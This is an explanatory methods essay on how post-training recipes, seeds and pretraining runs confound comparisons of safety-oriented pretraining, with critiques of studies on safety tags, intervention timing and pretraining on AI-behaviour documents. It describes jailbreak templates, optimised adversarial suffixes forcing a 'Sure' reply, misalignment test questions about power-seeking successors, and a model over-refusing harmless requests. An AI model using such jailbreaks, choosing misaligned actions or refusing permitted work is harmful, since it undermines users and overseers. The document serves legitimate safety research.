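For five invented attack success rates of 22%, 20%, 19%, 17% and 12%, the expected best (lowest) rate is 18% with one trial and 16.2% with two. The formula allows the same trial to appear twice, so it slightly understates the benefit of searching. Averaging the lower rate from every pair of different trials gives 15.7%. Both calculations assume the researcher drew the settings at random, so they fit random search better than a grid.

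In one experiment, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a neural network on film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did with more trials. In another, they compared freezing the weights of ELMo, an early pretrained language model, with fine-tuning them. Freezing gave the best expected result for budgets between about 6 hours and a day, while fine-tuning was better at larger budgets, such as ten days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a critical response, accepts that conclusions can reverse depending on the budget.

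Dodge and colleagues also explain which conclusions hold when tuning budgets are unequal. If the model with fewer trials wins, giving it more would not change the result, but if the model with more trials wins, the reason could be the model, the budget or both. Researchers who tuned B more than A in a safety study should therefore be cautious about concluding that B is safer. However, trial counts leave out some of the tuning effort. Other people have often spent years working on models similar to an ordinary control, which has already narrowed the range of sensible settings. Dodge and colleagues note that there may be no way to account for this.

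Their checklist asks researchers to report the search range, the number of trials, how they chose the values to try, the selection criterion and the winning settings. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, 74% reported at least some of the winning settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the search range. In a comparison of base models, a table of all trials in every arm, including failed trials, supplies most of this information and lets readers apply a different selection rule.

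The final runs with new seeds need their own safeguard against chance results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 versions of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with five seeds each. Because so many comparisons would produce some wins by chance, it required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. It concludes that changing DPO's loss function shifts results by about 1 percentage point, while changing model size shifts them by about 50. A study with two arms makes far fewer comparisons, but it also needs a stricter threshold if it reports many safety tests and highlights the best result.

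### What the search costs

Pretraining takes so much compute that a modest search over SFT and DPO settings adds little to the total. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, and each full run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour). They fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens and report about 449 trillion operations per second on each GPU. A standard estimate of the number of operations in training is 6 × weights × tokens.

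| Item | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6 × 6.9 billion × 4 billion ÷ 449 trillion per second | 102 |
| DPO | 5 hours × 6 GPUs | 30 |
| One full trial | 102 + 30 | 132 |
| Eight full trials | 8 × 132 | about 1,060 |

Eight trials add about 5% to the cost of an arm. At the $1.75 per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assume, that is about $1,900 on top of $35,000. Retraining with the chosen settings on three new seeds adds another 2%.

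The estimate is probably low. The same rule predicts about 14,000 GPU-hours for the 550 billion tokens of base-model training, but real runs seem to take around 40% more than the rule predicts. The DPO runs used B200 GPUs, which are faster than the H100s and GH200s used elsewhere in the project, so their hours aren't directly comparable. If SFT also takes 40% more and a B200 does the work of two of the older GPUs, eight trials would take about 8% of the compute for an arm. Neither this estimate nor the original one includes the safety and helpfulness tests, and both assume that every trial runs SFT and DPO to the end.

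Researchers can use less compute by tuning in stages. Eight DPO trials from a single SFT checkpoint take 240 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what eight full trials take. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports that short trial runs can substantially reduce the compute needed to choose settings. Before relying on short runs, a researcher should check in both arms that similar settings perform best in short and full runs.

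The search takes much more compute relative to the intervention when the intervention is confined to midtraining. If both arms branch from the same pretrained model and train on 50 billion further tokens, each arm's own training takes about 1,280 GPU-hours by the rule. Eight full trials then use more than four-fifths as much compute as the intervention itself. When there are many midtraining variants to compare, it may be better to screen them with a fixed recipe and tune the recipe only for the most promising variant and the control.

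Long RL runs change the compute estimate further. Tice and colleagues did not use RL, so their figures don't include the compute it needs. In RL, the model generates many replies, one token at a time, before each update, and a recipe may need thousands of updates. If one run took 1,000 GPU-hours, eight trials would take 8,000, or 40% of an arm's compute. Bansal and colleagues found that RL can also fail on some seeds, so one trial per setting could easily select a lucky run.

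Shortening the RL trials is risky because short trials favour settings that speed up early progress, and a base model that earns few rewards at first may need longer. A researcher with a limited budget can tune SFT and DPO for each base model, then run the full-length RL stage on both models at each of the same two or three learning rates. The researcher should state next to the result that the comparison covers only a small range of RL settings.

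## Testing whether the result depends on the recipe

A researcher who uses one fixed recipe, or runs one search per model, gets a single difference between A and B and cannot tell how much it would change under other settings. In a crossed design, the researcher trains every model under each of the same few settings and can measure how much the difference depends on the recipe. The same runs also give the fixed-recipe difference and the tuned difference.

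### The crossed design

The researcher chooses several recipes before seeing any safety results, post-trains both base models with each one, and repeats every combination with several seeds. The learning rate is usually the setting to vary. A sensible grid includes the rate the study would have used anyway, one lower rate and one higher rate. Testing three values of β at each learning rate would triple the number of runs, so on a limited budget it is better to vary one setting properly.

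In the two invented curves from earlier, A is safest at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and B at a quarter of that. Testing both arms at three learning rates, with three seeds per rate, takes 18 runs. Suppose attack success has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the averages fall exactly on the curves.

| Learning rate | A | B | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
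| 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28% | 18% | −10 | −13.6 to −6.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22% | 20% | −2 | −5.6 to +1.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 26% | +6 | +2.4 to +9.6 |

Each percentage averages three runs, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of √(2²/3 + 2²/3), or about 1.6 points. The intervals extend 2.2 standard errors each way because the researcher estimates the spread between seeds from only 18 runs.

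Each row gives a fixed-recipe difference. The tuned difference compares each arm at its own best learning rate and is 18 − 20 = −2 points, again with a standard error of 1.6. The interaction is how much the difference between arms changes when the recipe changes. Between the lowest and highest learning rates, it is 6 − (−10) = 16 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 and an interval from 11 to 21. It would be zero, apart from noise, if the learning rate did not affect the comparison.

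So the researcher may claim that B is safer at the lowest learning rate and less safe at the highest, and that the learning rate changes the comparison. The tuned difference doesn't show which model is safer, or that they are equally safe, because its interval includes both a useful benefit and a small harm. Detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five would take about 16 seeds per arm at the chosen settings.

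The tuned difference is also provisional because the best rate for each arm is at the edge of the grid. Adding a rate at each end for both arms takes another 12 runs.

Each arm's best rate should be the one with the best average over seeds, because *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many single runs scores substantially higher than a typical one. With averages of three seeds, luck lowers the best rate by the same amount in both arms, only about 0.1 points in this example.

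A common mistake is to compare whether each difference is statistically significant instead of testing the interaction. With these standard errors, a difference of −4 at one learning rate would be significant and a difference of −3 at another would not. But the two differ by only 1 point, which is well within the noise, so they give no reason to think the learning rate matters.

Both arms should use the same seeds, so that paired runs see the post-training examples in the same order and any seed effects they share cancel out. The benefit varies. When Lu and colleagues applied RL on finding greatest common divisors to their safety-trained and web-trained copies, the loss of refusals had standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.8 points across three seeds. The gap between the copies had a standard deviation of only 1.0, when independent noise would have given about 4.3. On a second arithmetic task,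 pairing did not help at all. With three seeds, both results could be partly chance, but pairing requires no extra runs.

The whole grid takes about 2,400 GPU-hours, or around 6% of the compute for two arms, based on the earlier estimate of compute per trial for a 6.9-billion-weight model.

### Reading the pattern

If the difference has the same sign and a similar size at every setting, the researcher can report one figure and the range of settings it covers. For example, *Mashup Learning* (2026) compared two starting points for fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model, one of them built from earlier fine-tuned checkpoints, at five learning rates with three seeds. The built starting point led by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points of accuracy at every rate. Judging whether the sizes are similar requires an interval, though. In the 18-run grid, the interval on the interaction is about 5 points each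 way, so a lead that shrank from 8 points to 4 could be mistaken for a constant one.

When the same model leads under every recipe but the size of the gap varies, the direction is the finding and the sizes belong in a table or curve. *XPERT* (2026) tried three learning rates and found that its way of initialising a model beat training from scratch at all of them, while the model trained from scratch varied much more with the rate. Reporting the gap at only one rate would have made the benefit look larger or smaller than it usually is. A gap in attack success may also shrink because both models now comply with very little. If A's rate falls from 40% to 4% and B's from 20% to 2%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, but B still complies half as often as A. Publishing the raw rates lets readers see whether this happened.

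If the safety ranking reverses within the plausible range, we can't claim that B is safer in general. This happens in the invented grid, where B is safer at learning rates below roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶ and less safe above, though the crossing point is only loosely known. Reporting the result this way lets developers look up their own recipe.

If the difference reverses only at settings nobody would use, the main claim stands, but the report should mention the reversal. The researcher should set the limits on usable settings before seeing the results, because it is easy to choose them dishonestly afterwards. The limits can come from published recipes or from a minimum level of helpfulness that a usable assistant has to meet. Published recipes vary considerably. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on 1-billion-weight models at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and another 2026 study, described below, used 2.5 ×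 10⁻⁶ for models of the same size. They used different versions of the DPO loss, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a fourfold range like the one in the grid is not unusual.

Lu and colleagues also lowered their own DPO learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Both copies lost fewer refusals, and the safety-trained copy kept its advantage. This is good evidence that which copy does better doesn't depend on one learning rate, although two rates are too few to show at what rate the result might reverse.

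### Three sources of noise

The standard errors above account only for noise from the post-training seed. A safety comparison has at least two other sources of noise, and collecting more data to reduce one does little to reduce the others.

The first source of noise is the test itself. A different set of harmful prompts would give a somewhat different attack success rate, and so would a new sample of replies to the same prompts. Researchers often understate this noise by counting every reply as an independent observation. Suppose a test samples 20 replies to each of 200 prompts and the model complies 20% of the time. Treating the 4,000 replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as large, and the standard error is about 2 points. *evalci* (2026), which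 describes software for such calculations, cites work showing that standard errors that account for this clustering can be more than three times those that ignore it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the underlying statistics. Giving both arms the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt removes the part of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder for every model.

Post-training seeds add variation that testing on more prompts cannot reveal. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instruction data with five seeds each and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. The widest range came from a 1-billion-weight Llama model after four epochs, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the seed. Some of that range comes from randomness in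 the replies, since retesting a single model also changed its score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separated these two sources of variation by changing only the seed. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

The remaining source of variation is the pretraining run. If someone pretrained A again on the same data, the new base model and the assistant made from it would differ somewhat from the originals. Most studies have one base model per arm, so they cannot measure this difference. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) pretrained several models of images and text ten times each. LXMERT's first run turned out to be the worst, scoring 10 points below the model's average on one retrieval test. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added nine pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, up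 to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers, which a researcher with one run per arm could not recognise.

Extra post-training seeds cannot fix this, because they all start from the same two base models. They measure the difference between *this* A and *this* B more precisely, but they cannot show whether the intervention or the particular pretraining run caused it.

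### Identically trained models that fail on different jailbreaks

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this noise for safety. They used DataDecide, a public suite with three 1-billion-weight base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for a dataset differ only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues put each of the 75 models through the same SFT and DPO twice, with different post-training seeds, to produce 150 assistants. They then sampled 20 replies from every assistant to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusals.

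After correcting for sampling noise, the prompt-by-prompt rates of non-refusal for assistants made from the same base model correlated at 0.984 on average. The correlation was 0.811 when the base models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. Which jailbreaks worked on a model therefore depended much more on the pretraining run than on the dataset. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one assistant was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed.

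Giving A and B the same pretraining seed is unlikely to remove the chance differences between them. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, and the resulting assistants correlated with the originals and with each other at only about 0.84. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny discrepancies this causes grow during training.

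Studies of safety interventions usually measure how often a model complies, and the dataset mattered more for that measure. The average non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between datasets, 2.7 between base models trained on the same dataset, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The noise was still large enough that when Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one assistant trained on each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked them in the opposite order from the averages over all six assistants per dataset.

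With n base models per arm and k post-training seeds for each, the standard error of an arm's average is

√( 2.7²/n + 2.1²/(nk) )

Increasing k shrinks only the second term. For two arms with the same design, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single arm.

| Base models per arm | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error, one arm | Standard error, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
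| 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

If the invented grid had the same variation between base models, the standard error of each difference, for any claim about the intervention itself, would rise from 1.6 to about 4.2 points. The 10-point advantage at the lowest learning rate would still be more than two standard errors from zero, but the 6-point disadvantage at the highest learning rate would not.

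The interaction is a harder case. If a lucky pretraining run makes B safer by the same amount at every learning rate, that luck cancels when the researcher subtracts one difference from the other. But pretraining runs may also vary in which learning rate suits them, and that variation doesn't cancel. Chang and colleagues used one set of post-training settings throughout, so their figures don't measure it.

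They did change the safety examples in SFT for three of the base models, keeping the number of examples the same. Assistants trained from the same base model on different safety data correlated at only 0.558, so new safety data changed which jailbreaks worked far more than a new pretraining run did. A jailbreak-by-jailbreak comparison of A and B may therefore be a poor guide to the results under another recipe's safety data.

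The sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain. The automatic judge often misclassified refusals as compliance. Its average non-refusal rate was 53%, which an audit against human labels lowered to about 28%. With a second judge, the spread between datasets fell to 1.7 points, less than the 2.4-point spread between base models. The 25 datasets are also ordinary pretraining corpora, and a deliberate safety intervention could easily have a larger effect than the choice among them. Larger models may also vary either less or more.

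Chang and colleagues spent about 745 GPU-hours on repeating one pretraining run and about 30 on each post-training run. Someone who has to pay for both gets the most precision for a given budget when k is about

√( (745/30) × (2.1²/2.7²) ) ≈ 4

so four post-training seeds per base model is reasonable, and any money beyond that should go to new base models.

Few groups can afford to repeat a large pretraining run, but partial substitutes exist. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) ran most of its comparisons once, but used three pretraining seeds per arm for the comparison its conclusions relied on most. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of a run, on three separate sets of data, and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in average benchmark accuracy. The three models shared nine-tenths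 of their training, so this probably understates the variation between full runs. Benchmark accuracy may also vary less than refusal does.

When the intervention is a short midtraining stage, repeating that stage in both arms takes much less compute than repeating a full pretraining run. Lu and colleagues used their three seeds for SFT, DPO and testing, so the seeds do not capture variation from the stage that distinguished their copies. Other parts of their study help make up for this. They rebuilt the safety-trained copy with a single pass over its data and still found most of the benefit. They also repeated the comparison on Pythia, another model family, where the safety-trained copy's advantage was 14.8 points, compared with 8.2 originally. A second control, trained on web text with a different filter, showed no such benefit. Including a second control is useful because the gap between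 the two controls gives a rough idea of how much base models can differ without the intervention.

### Checks for a small budget

If 18 runs are too many, the most useful check is to add a lower and a higher learning rate for the two most important arms, usually the control and the strongest intervention. With one seed each, that takes four extra runs. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, the change in the gap between the two arms from the lower rate to the higher one has a standard error of 4 points. The check would detect the 16-point change in the invented example but miss a 5-point one.

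The next test is a swap, in which the researcher runs each arm with the other's tuned settings. It takes only two extra runs per seed, but it ranks second for most studies because it requires a finished search for both arms. In the example, A has an attack success rate of 28% at B's settings, and B has 26% at A's settings. Each arm does 8 points worse with the other's settings, and the four results together show the reversal. If neither arm had done worse, the difference between their tuned settings would probably have been due to chance. *PMO-Dock* (2026) made a similar comparison for programs that design molecules, testing them with settings chosen on related tasks and with the best settings for each task. Some programs barely changed, while others did well only with settings tuned on a similar task.

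Testing saved intermediate checkpoints requires no extra training. Lu and colleagues tested their copies repeatedly during DPO. The safety-trained copy began with slightly fewer refusals than the web-trained one, but overtook it partway through and finished with more. Stopping DPO very early would have reversed the ranking. This check ranks last because it covers only the length of training. A checkpoint from halfway through also isn't equivalent to a run half as long, since the learning rate hasn't finished falling.

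### Questions for judging a published comparison

- Which model did somebody originally tune the post-training settings on, and does it resemble one arm more than the other?
- Did both arms run at more than one learning rate, and does the paper give each arm's raw rate at every one?
- If the paper says the recipe made no difference, how large an interaction could its data have missed?
- Do the error bars cover prompts, post-training seeds or pretraining runs? An error bar from prompts alone is usually too narrow.
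- How many base models does each arm have? With one, is there a second control, a repeated midtraining stage or another model family?
- Are the two assistants about equally helpful at the settings where the paper compares their safety?
- Does the conclusion name the recipe, or does it claim that the pretraining is safer in general?

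## Published studies that gave every base model the same post-training

Three related studies of safety-oriented pretraining used the same post-training recipe for every base model and attributed the remaining differences to pretraining. The reported differences are large, but each depends on something done after pretraining, such as an extra round of fine-tuning, a special decoding method or the choice of safety data.

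### A gap that appears only after further fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and used another language model to rewrite the harmful part. They turned moderately harmful text into educational material that explained the risks, and the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. In some training runs, they also inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions in unsafe text.

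SafeBeam, a decoding method, works only with models that have learned the tag. It builds several candidate replies in parallel. At each step it discards the half most likely to produce the tag next, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

Maini and colleagues then instruction-tuned every arm on the same mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples, except that the tag-trained arms also received tagged examples. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no safety examples. They measured attack success at each stage.

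| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, all three rates are so close to zero that the test can hardly distinguish the models. The gap reappears only after fine-tuning on GSM8K's maths problems, so that step determines the main result.

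The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% in Maini and colleagues' abstract compares the first and last columns (the table has 8.3% because of rounding), which differ in decoding method as well as pretraining. With ordinary decoding in both arms, the rate falls from 38.8% to 23.0%, a difference of 15.8 percentage points, or about half the fall in the abstract. The 23.0% figure also appears in a separate comparison of the data changes, which suggests that this arm had no tags. If so, the other 14.7 points come from the combination of tags in pretraining, tagged examples in instruction tuning and SafeBeam.

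#### How hard the maths fine-tuning was

Maini and colleagues' 2025 preprint and its appendices don't give a learning rate, number of epochs or seed for either fine-tuning stage. Their project page listed the training code as still to come. The model card for the instruction-tuned release, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, gives pretraining settings, including a seed of 42, but these don't apply to the GSM8K stage.

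In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same kind of model for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, both in instruction tuning and on GSM8K. This is the best available guide to the original settings, which were probably similar because all five researchers had worked on the earlier study. They used a batch size of 4 for instruction tuning. If they used the same batch size for GSM8K, one epoch of its roughly 7,500 training problems would take about 1,900 updates.

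These settings matter because the size of the gap depends on how much safety tuning the maths fine-tuning removes. A rough estimate of this effect can assume that each model moves the same fraction of the way from its instruction-tuned rate back to its base-model rate, and that both use ordinary decoding.

| Share of the way back | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
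| 10% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 22.9% | 14.8% | 8.1 points |
| 87.5% | 38.8% | 25.3% | 13.5 points |

The last row uses the share that the standard model actually lost. A gentler maths stage could therefore have left a gap of only a few points between the same two base models. A developer who fine-tunes more gently, or who mixes some safety examples into the maths data, might see little benefit from the safety pretraining.

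Maini and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained models as much more robust to fine-tuning. Readers objected in public discussion that the rates after GSM8K mostly reflect the lower rates of the base models. The numbers largely support the objection. The safety-pretrained model moved 79% of the way back, and the control moved 87.5%. If both had moved 87.5%, the gap between them would have been 13.5 points instead of 15.8, so greater resistance to fine-tuning accounts for only about 2 points. Other readers replied that the safety-pretrained model was still ahead at every stage. This is also true, and it matters more to someone choosing between the two models.

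This split is only approximate because the base-model test had models continue harmful passages, while the later tests used direct requests. A model's base rate therefore isn't exactly the level fine-tuning would return it to. It would also help to know how well each model learned the maths. If one arm reached the same accuracy with smaller changes to its weights, comparing the arms at equal maths accuracy would be fairer than comparing them after one epoch.

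#### Which of the smaller differences to believe

Maini and colleagues also added the data changes one at a time and measured attack success after GSM8K. The rate was 38.8% for the control and rose to 43.8% with training only on text with a harm score of 0. Adding the rewritten text lowered it to 33.6%, then the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1% and the moral lessons to 23.0% (this last number is from the figure, but the accompanying text gives 20.0%).

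They conclude that filtering alone makes models less safe, because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the 5-point rise is weak evidence. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, a difference between two single runs had a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the noise here was similar, the filtering result is about one standard error from zero, the benefit of the moral lessons is less than half a standard error, and the full 15.8-point difference is more than three standard errors. The two studies used different tests, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that the combined effect is much more reliable than the effects of the individual steps.

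On 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the safety-pretrained model was no more likely to refuse than the control, and it gave more helpful answers. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues nevertheless mention a modest drawback from over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a study of a different pretraining method, reports that the released model tended to refuse harmless requests, such as one to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and one for a nappy advertisement. Two examples don't establish a rate, but neither request sounds dangerous, so a test made of dangerous-sounding requests could miss this kind of refusal.

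*Beyond Safe Data* also shows why attack success rates from different studies shouldn't go in the same column. It inserted short reflections on safety into the pretraining text of models that also had 1.7 billion weights. In its base-model test, the attack success rate was 9.89% for the control and 2.92% and 1.01% for the two versions of the method. The test appears to use the same set of prompts on which Maini and colleagues' control scored 44.1%. The 34-point difference between the two controls is larger than most of the effects in this section, and it could come from the pretraining data, the sampling or the judge.

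### Tags learned in pretraining or only in instruction tuning

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tag has to be present in pretraining. They compared their tag-pretrained model with one that had standard pretraining and was trained with the tag only during instruction tuning. After training on GSM8K, attack success was about 8% for the tag-pretrained model and about 30% for the other. They conclude that adding the tag late gives only superficial protection.

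Giving the control the tagged examples was a good choice. Its 30% figure, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary control, suggests that the examples may help somewhat. But the gap of about 22 points between 30% and 8% can't be attributed to the timing of the tag alone. The 8% figure matches the SafeBeam result in the main comparison, but Maini and colleagues don't specify the decoding method for the 30% figure, so the two methods may differ. The term "standard pretraining" also suggests that the control with tagged examples had none of the rewritten text, refusal dialogues or moral lessons. If so, the two models differed in most of their safety data as well as in when the tag was added to their training.

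The shared recipe may also have suited the tag-pretrained model better. That model had already learned what the tag meant, while the other had to learn it as a new token from a small share of one fine-tuning dataset, which may have been far too little. To test this, a researcher could give the second model two or five times as many tagged examples, with SafeBeam switched on for both models. If the second model's attack success stayed near 30%, the case for tagging in pretraining would be much stronger. If it fell most of the way to 8%, late tagging would provide most of the benefit with much less compute.

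### Starting the interventions later in pretraining

Sam and colleagues studied when to introduce the same interventions during pretraining. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models switched from text that the classifier had rated safe to the mixture containing the safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth saw only the safe text. They trained versions with and without the tag.

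All the models then received the instruction tuning and the GSM8K stage described above, with a single value for each setting. Sam and colleagues don't describe a search over these settings, so these are all fixed-recipe comparisons. The table shows which start time gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60%; safe text only was worst | 0% |
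| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

For the optimised jailbreaks, an algorithm searched, separately for each model, for a string of tokens that would make the model begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure".

The best start time depends on the decoding method. Beginning with a phase of safe text seems to help with ordinary sampling but usually doesn't with SafeBeam, probably because training with the tag from the start teaches the model a more reliable link between the tag and harmful content. A simple classifier on the models' internal activations separated safe from harmful text best in the models trained with the tag throughout, which supports this explanation. Testing only one decoding method would have led to a recommended start time that was wrong for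 the other.

The ranking also changes during post-training. Starting after 60% of pretraining looks good in the base model, but starting at 0% or 20% gives better results after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Since every model had the same fine-tuning, either the late-start model keeps less of its safety or the settings suit it less well. Repeating the fine-tuning at a lower and a higher learning rate would help show which explanation is right.

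#### Timing or amount

A model that switches later also gets less intervention data. The four models trained on the altered mixture for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens, so a difference between them could come from the timing or the amount of intervention data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more intervention data didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

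That reply rules out the simplest version of the worry, that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, and that would produce the same pattern under ordinary sampling. A cleaner experiment would train two models on 240 billion tokens each of the altered mixture, one at the beginning of pretraining and the other at the end, and use safe text for the rest of pretraining.

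Chance is another possibility. The shaded error bands for attack success show the variation across five sets of sampled replies from the same model, not across new fine-tuning or pretraining runs. SafeBeam always produces the same reply, so its results have no error bands, even though retraining the model would change those results.

The models differ in ordinary ability too. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the models that started at 0%, 20% and 60% had accuracies of 12.7%, 10.0% and 5.8%, and the model that saw only safe text had 6.0%. The average over seven tests varied much less, from 35.6% to 37.2%. Sam and colleagues reasonably conclude that the interventions did no obvious damage, but the gap in factual knowledge means that these base models differ in more than safety.

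More fine-tuning runs would have needed little extra compute. Each pretraining run took about 5,000 GPU-hours (32 GPUs for six or seven days), while each fine-tuning run took about 16. Testing all four start times at three learning rates with three seeds each would take 36 runs and roughly 580 GPU-hours, around 3% of the compute for the four pretraining runs. This would show whether the best start time depends on the recipe, though not how much the results vary between pretraining runs.

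### Pretraining on documents about AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues studied a different kind of safety. They wanted to know whether a model trained on text about misbehaving AI systems becomes more likely to misbehave itself. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion. There were four arms:

- an unfiltered control, built on a checkpoint from an earlier project;
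- a filtered model, trained without most text about AI;
- a model given extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly;
- a model given extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

The synthetic documents amounted to about 1% of the training tokens and included news stories, research papers and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action, for example whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing would give a rate of 50%. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats, with both orders of the answers.

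| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered control | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each question in the first group, so a model could have done well there by learning the preferred answers. The column on the right is an important check on this because they wrote no documents for the second group, and the alignment documents helped just as much there. But the misalignment documents had no effect on the second group, and the 51% in the first is about what guessing would give. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bad examples do harm.

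#### The post-training recipe and where it came from

All four arms had the same post-training, which consisted of two epochs of SFT on Olmo 3's public instruction data and then DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. *WildTrace*'s learning rates for the similarly sized Olmo 3 base model, 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, are a rough guide to the settings used.

The post-training recipe came from Olmo 3, so it wasn't designed for any of the four arms, though it probably suits the control best. Olmo 3 also had more than ten times as much pretraining as these models. If longer pretraining makes models more fragile, as Springer and colleagues found with small models, the recipe may be fairly gentle here, which would leave more of the effects of pretraining in place.

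After post-training, with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the misalignment rate was 34% for the control and 9% for the alignment-document model. The gap between them was 36 points before post-training and 25 after. Part of the control's drop from 45% to 34% comes from the new system prompt, so these figures don't measure the effect of SFT and DPO alone.

A 25-point gap is too large to come from chance variation between pretraining runs, unless runs vary far more on this test than on jailbreaks. A modest mismatch in the learning rate also seems unlikely to explain the gap, since it was present in the base models. So the study gives good evidence that the benefit persists after this post-training recipe. It can't show whether the benefit would persist after a harsher recipe, or one whose safety data dealt directly with deception and power-seeking.

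Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples in their post-training data mostly concern misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous instructions. They suggest that this mismatch with the test explains why the alignment-document model became slightly *more* misaligned after post-training. It also means the control received little direct training on the behaviour being tested. If a developer added a few thousand post-training examples of AI systems declining to deceive or seize power, the control might catch up. Testing this would be the most informative addition to the study for anyone deciding whether to pay for alignment documents in pretraining.

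The study also has just one base model per arm, and its error bars cover only the eight question formats. It includes no RL stage, where many developers now do much of their post-training. The test records which of two written options a model chooses, and a model that chooses well might still act differently when carrying out a task.

Adding the alignment documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, produced most of the benefit, so a researcher planning a similar study could start from an existing pretrained model and repeat just that stage. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven ability tests by at most 4 points.

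In public discussion of the study, one reader expected filtering to help directly but also to cause some misalignment indirectly, because an action may have different implications for a model than for its developers. The filtered base model's lower misalignment rate fits the predicted direct benefit, but a two-option test may not be able to detect the indirect harm.

### Why misalignment documents may have lowered misalignment

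Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the control after the same SFT and DPO as the others, with or without the system prompt. Before post-training, it had been the most misaligned of the four models on the questions with matching documents. With the prompt, its misalignment rate after post-training was between the alignment-document model's 9% and the control's 34%. In further experiments, models given misalignment documents late in training remained more misaligned than the control after post-training, as expected.

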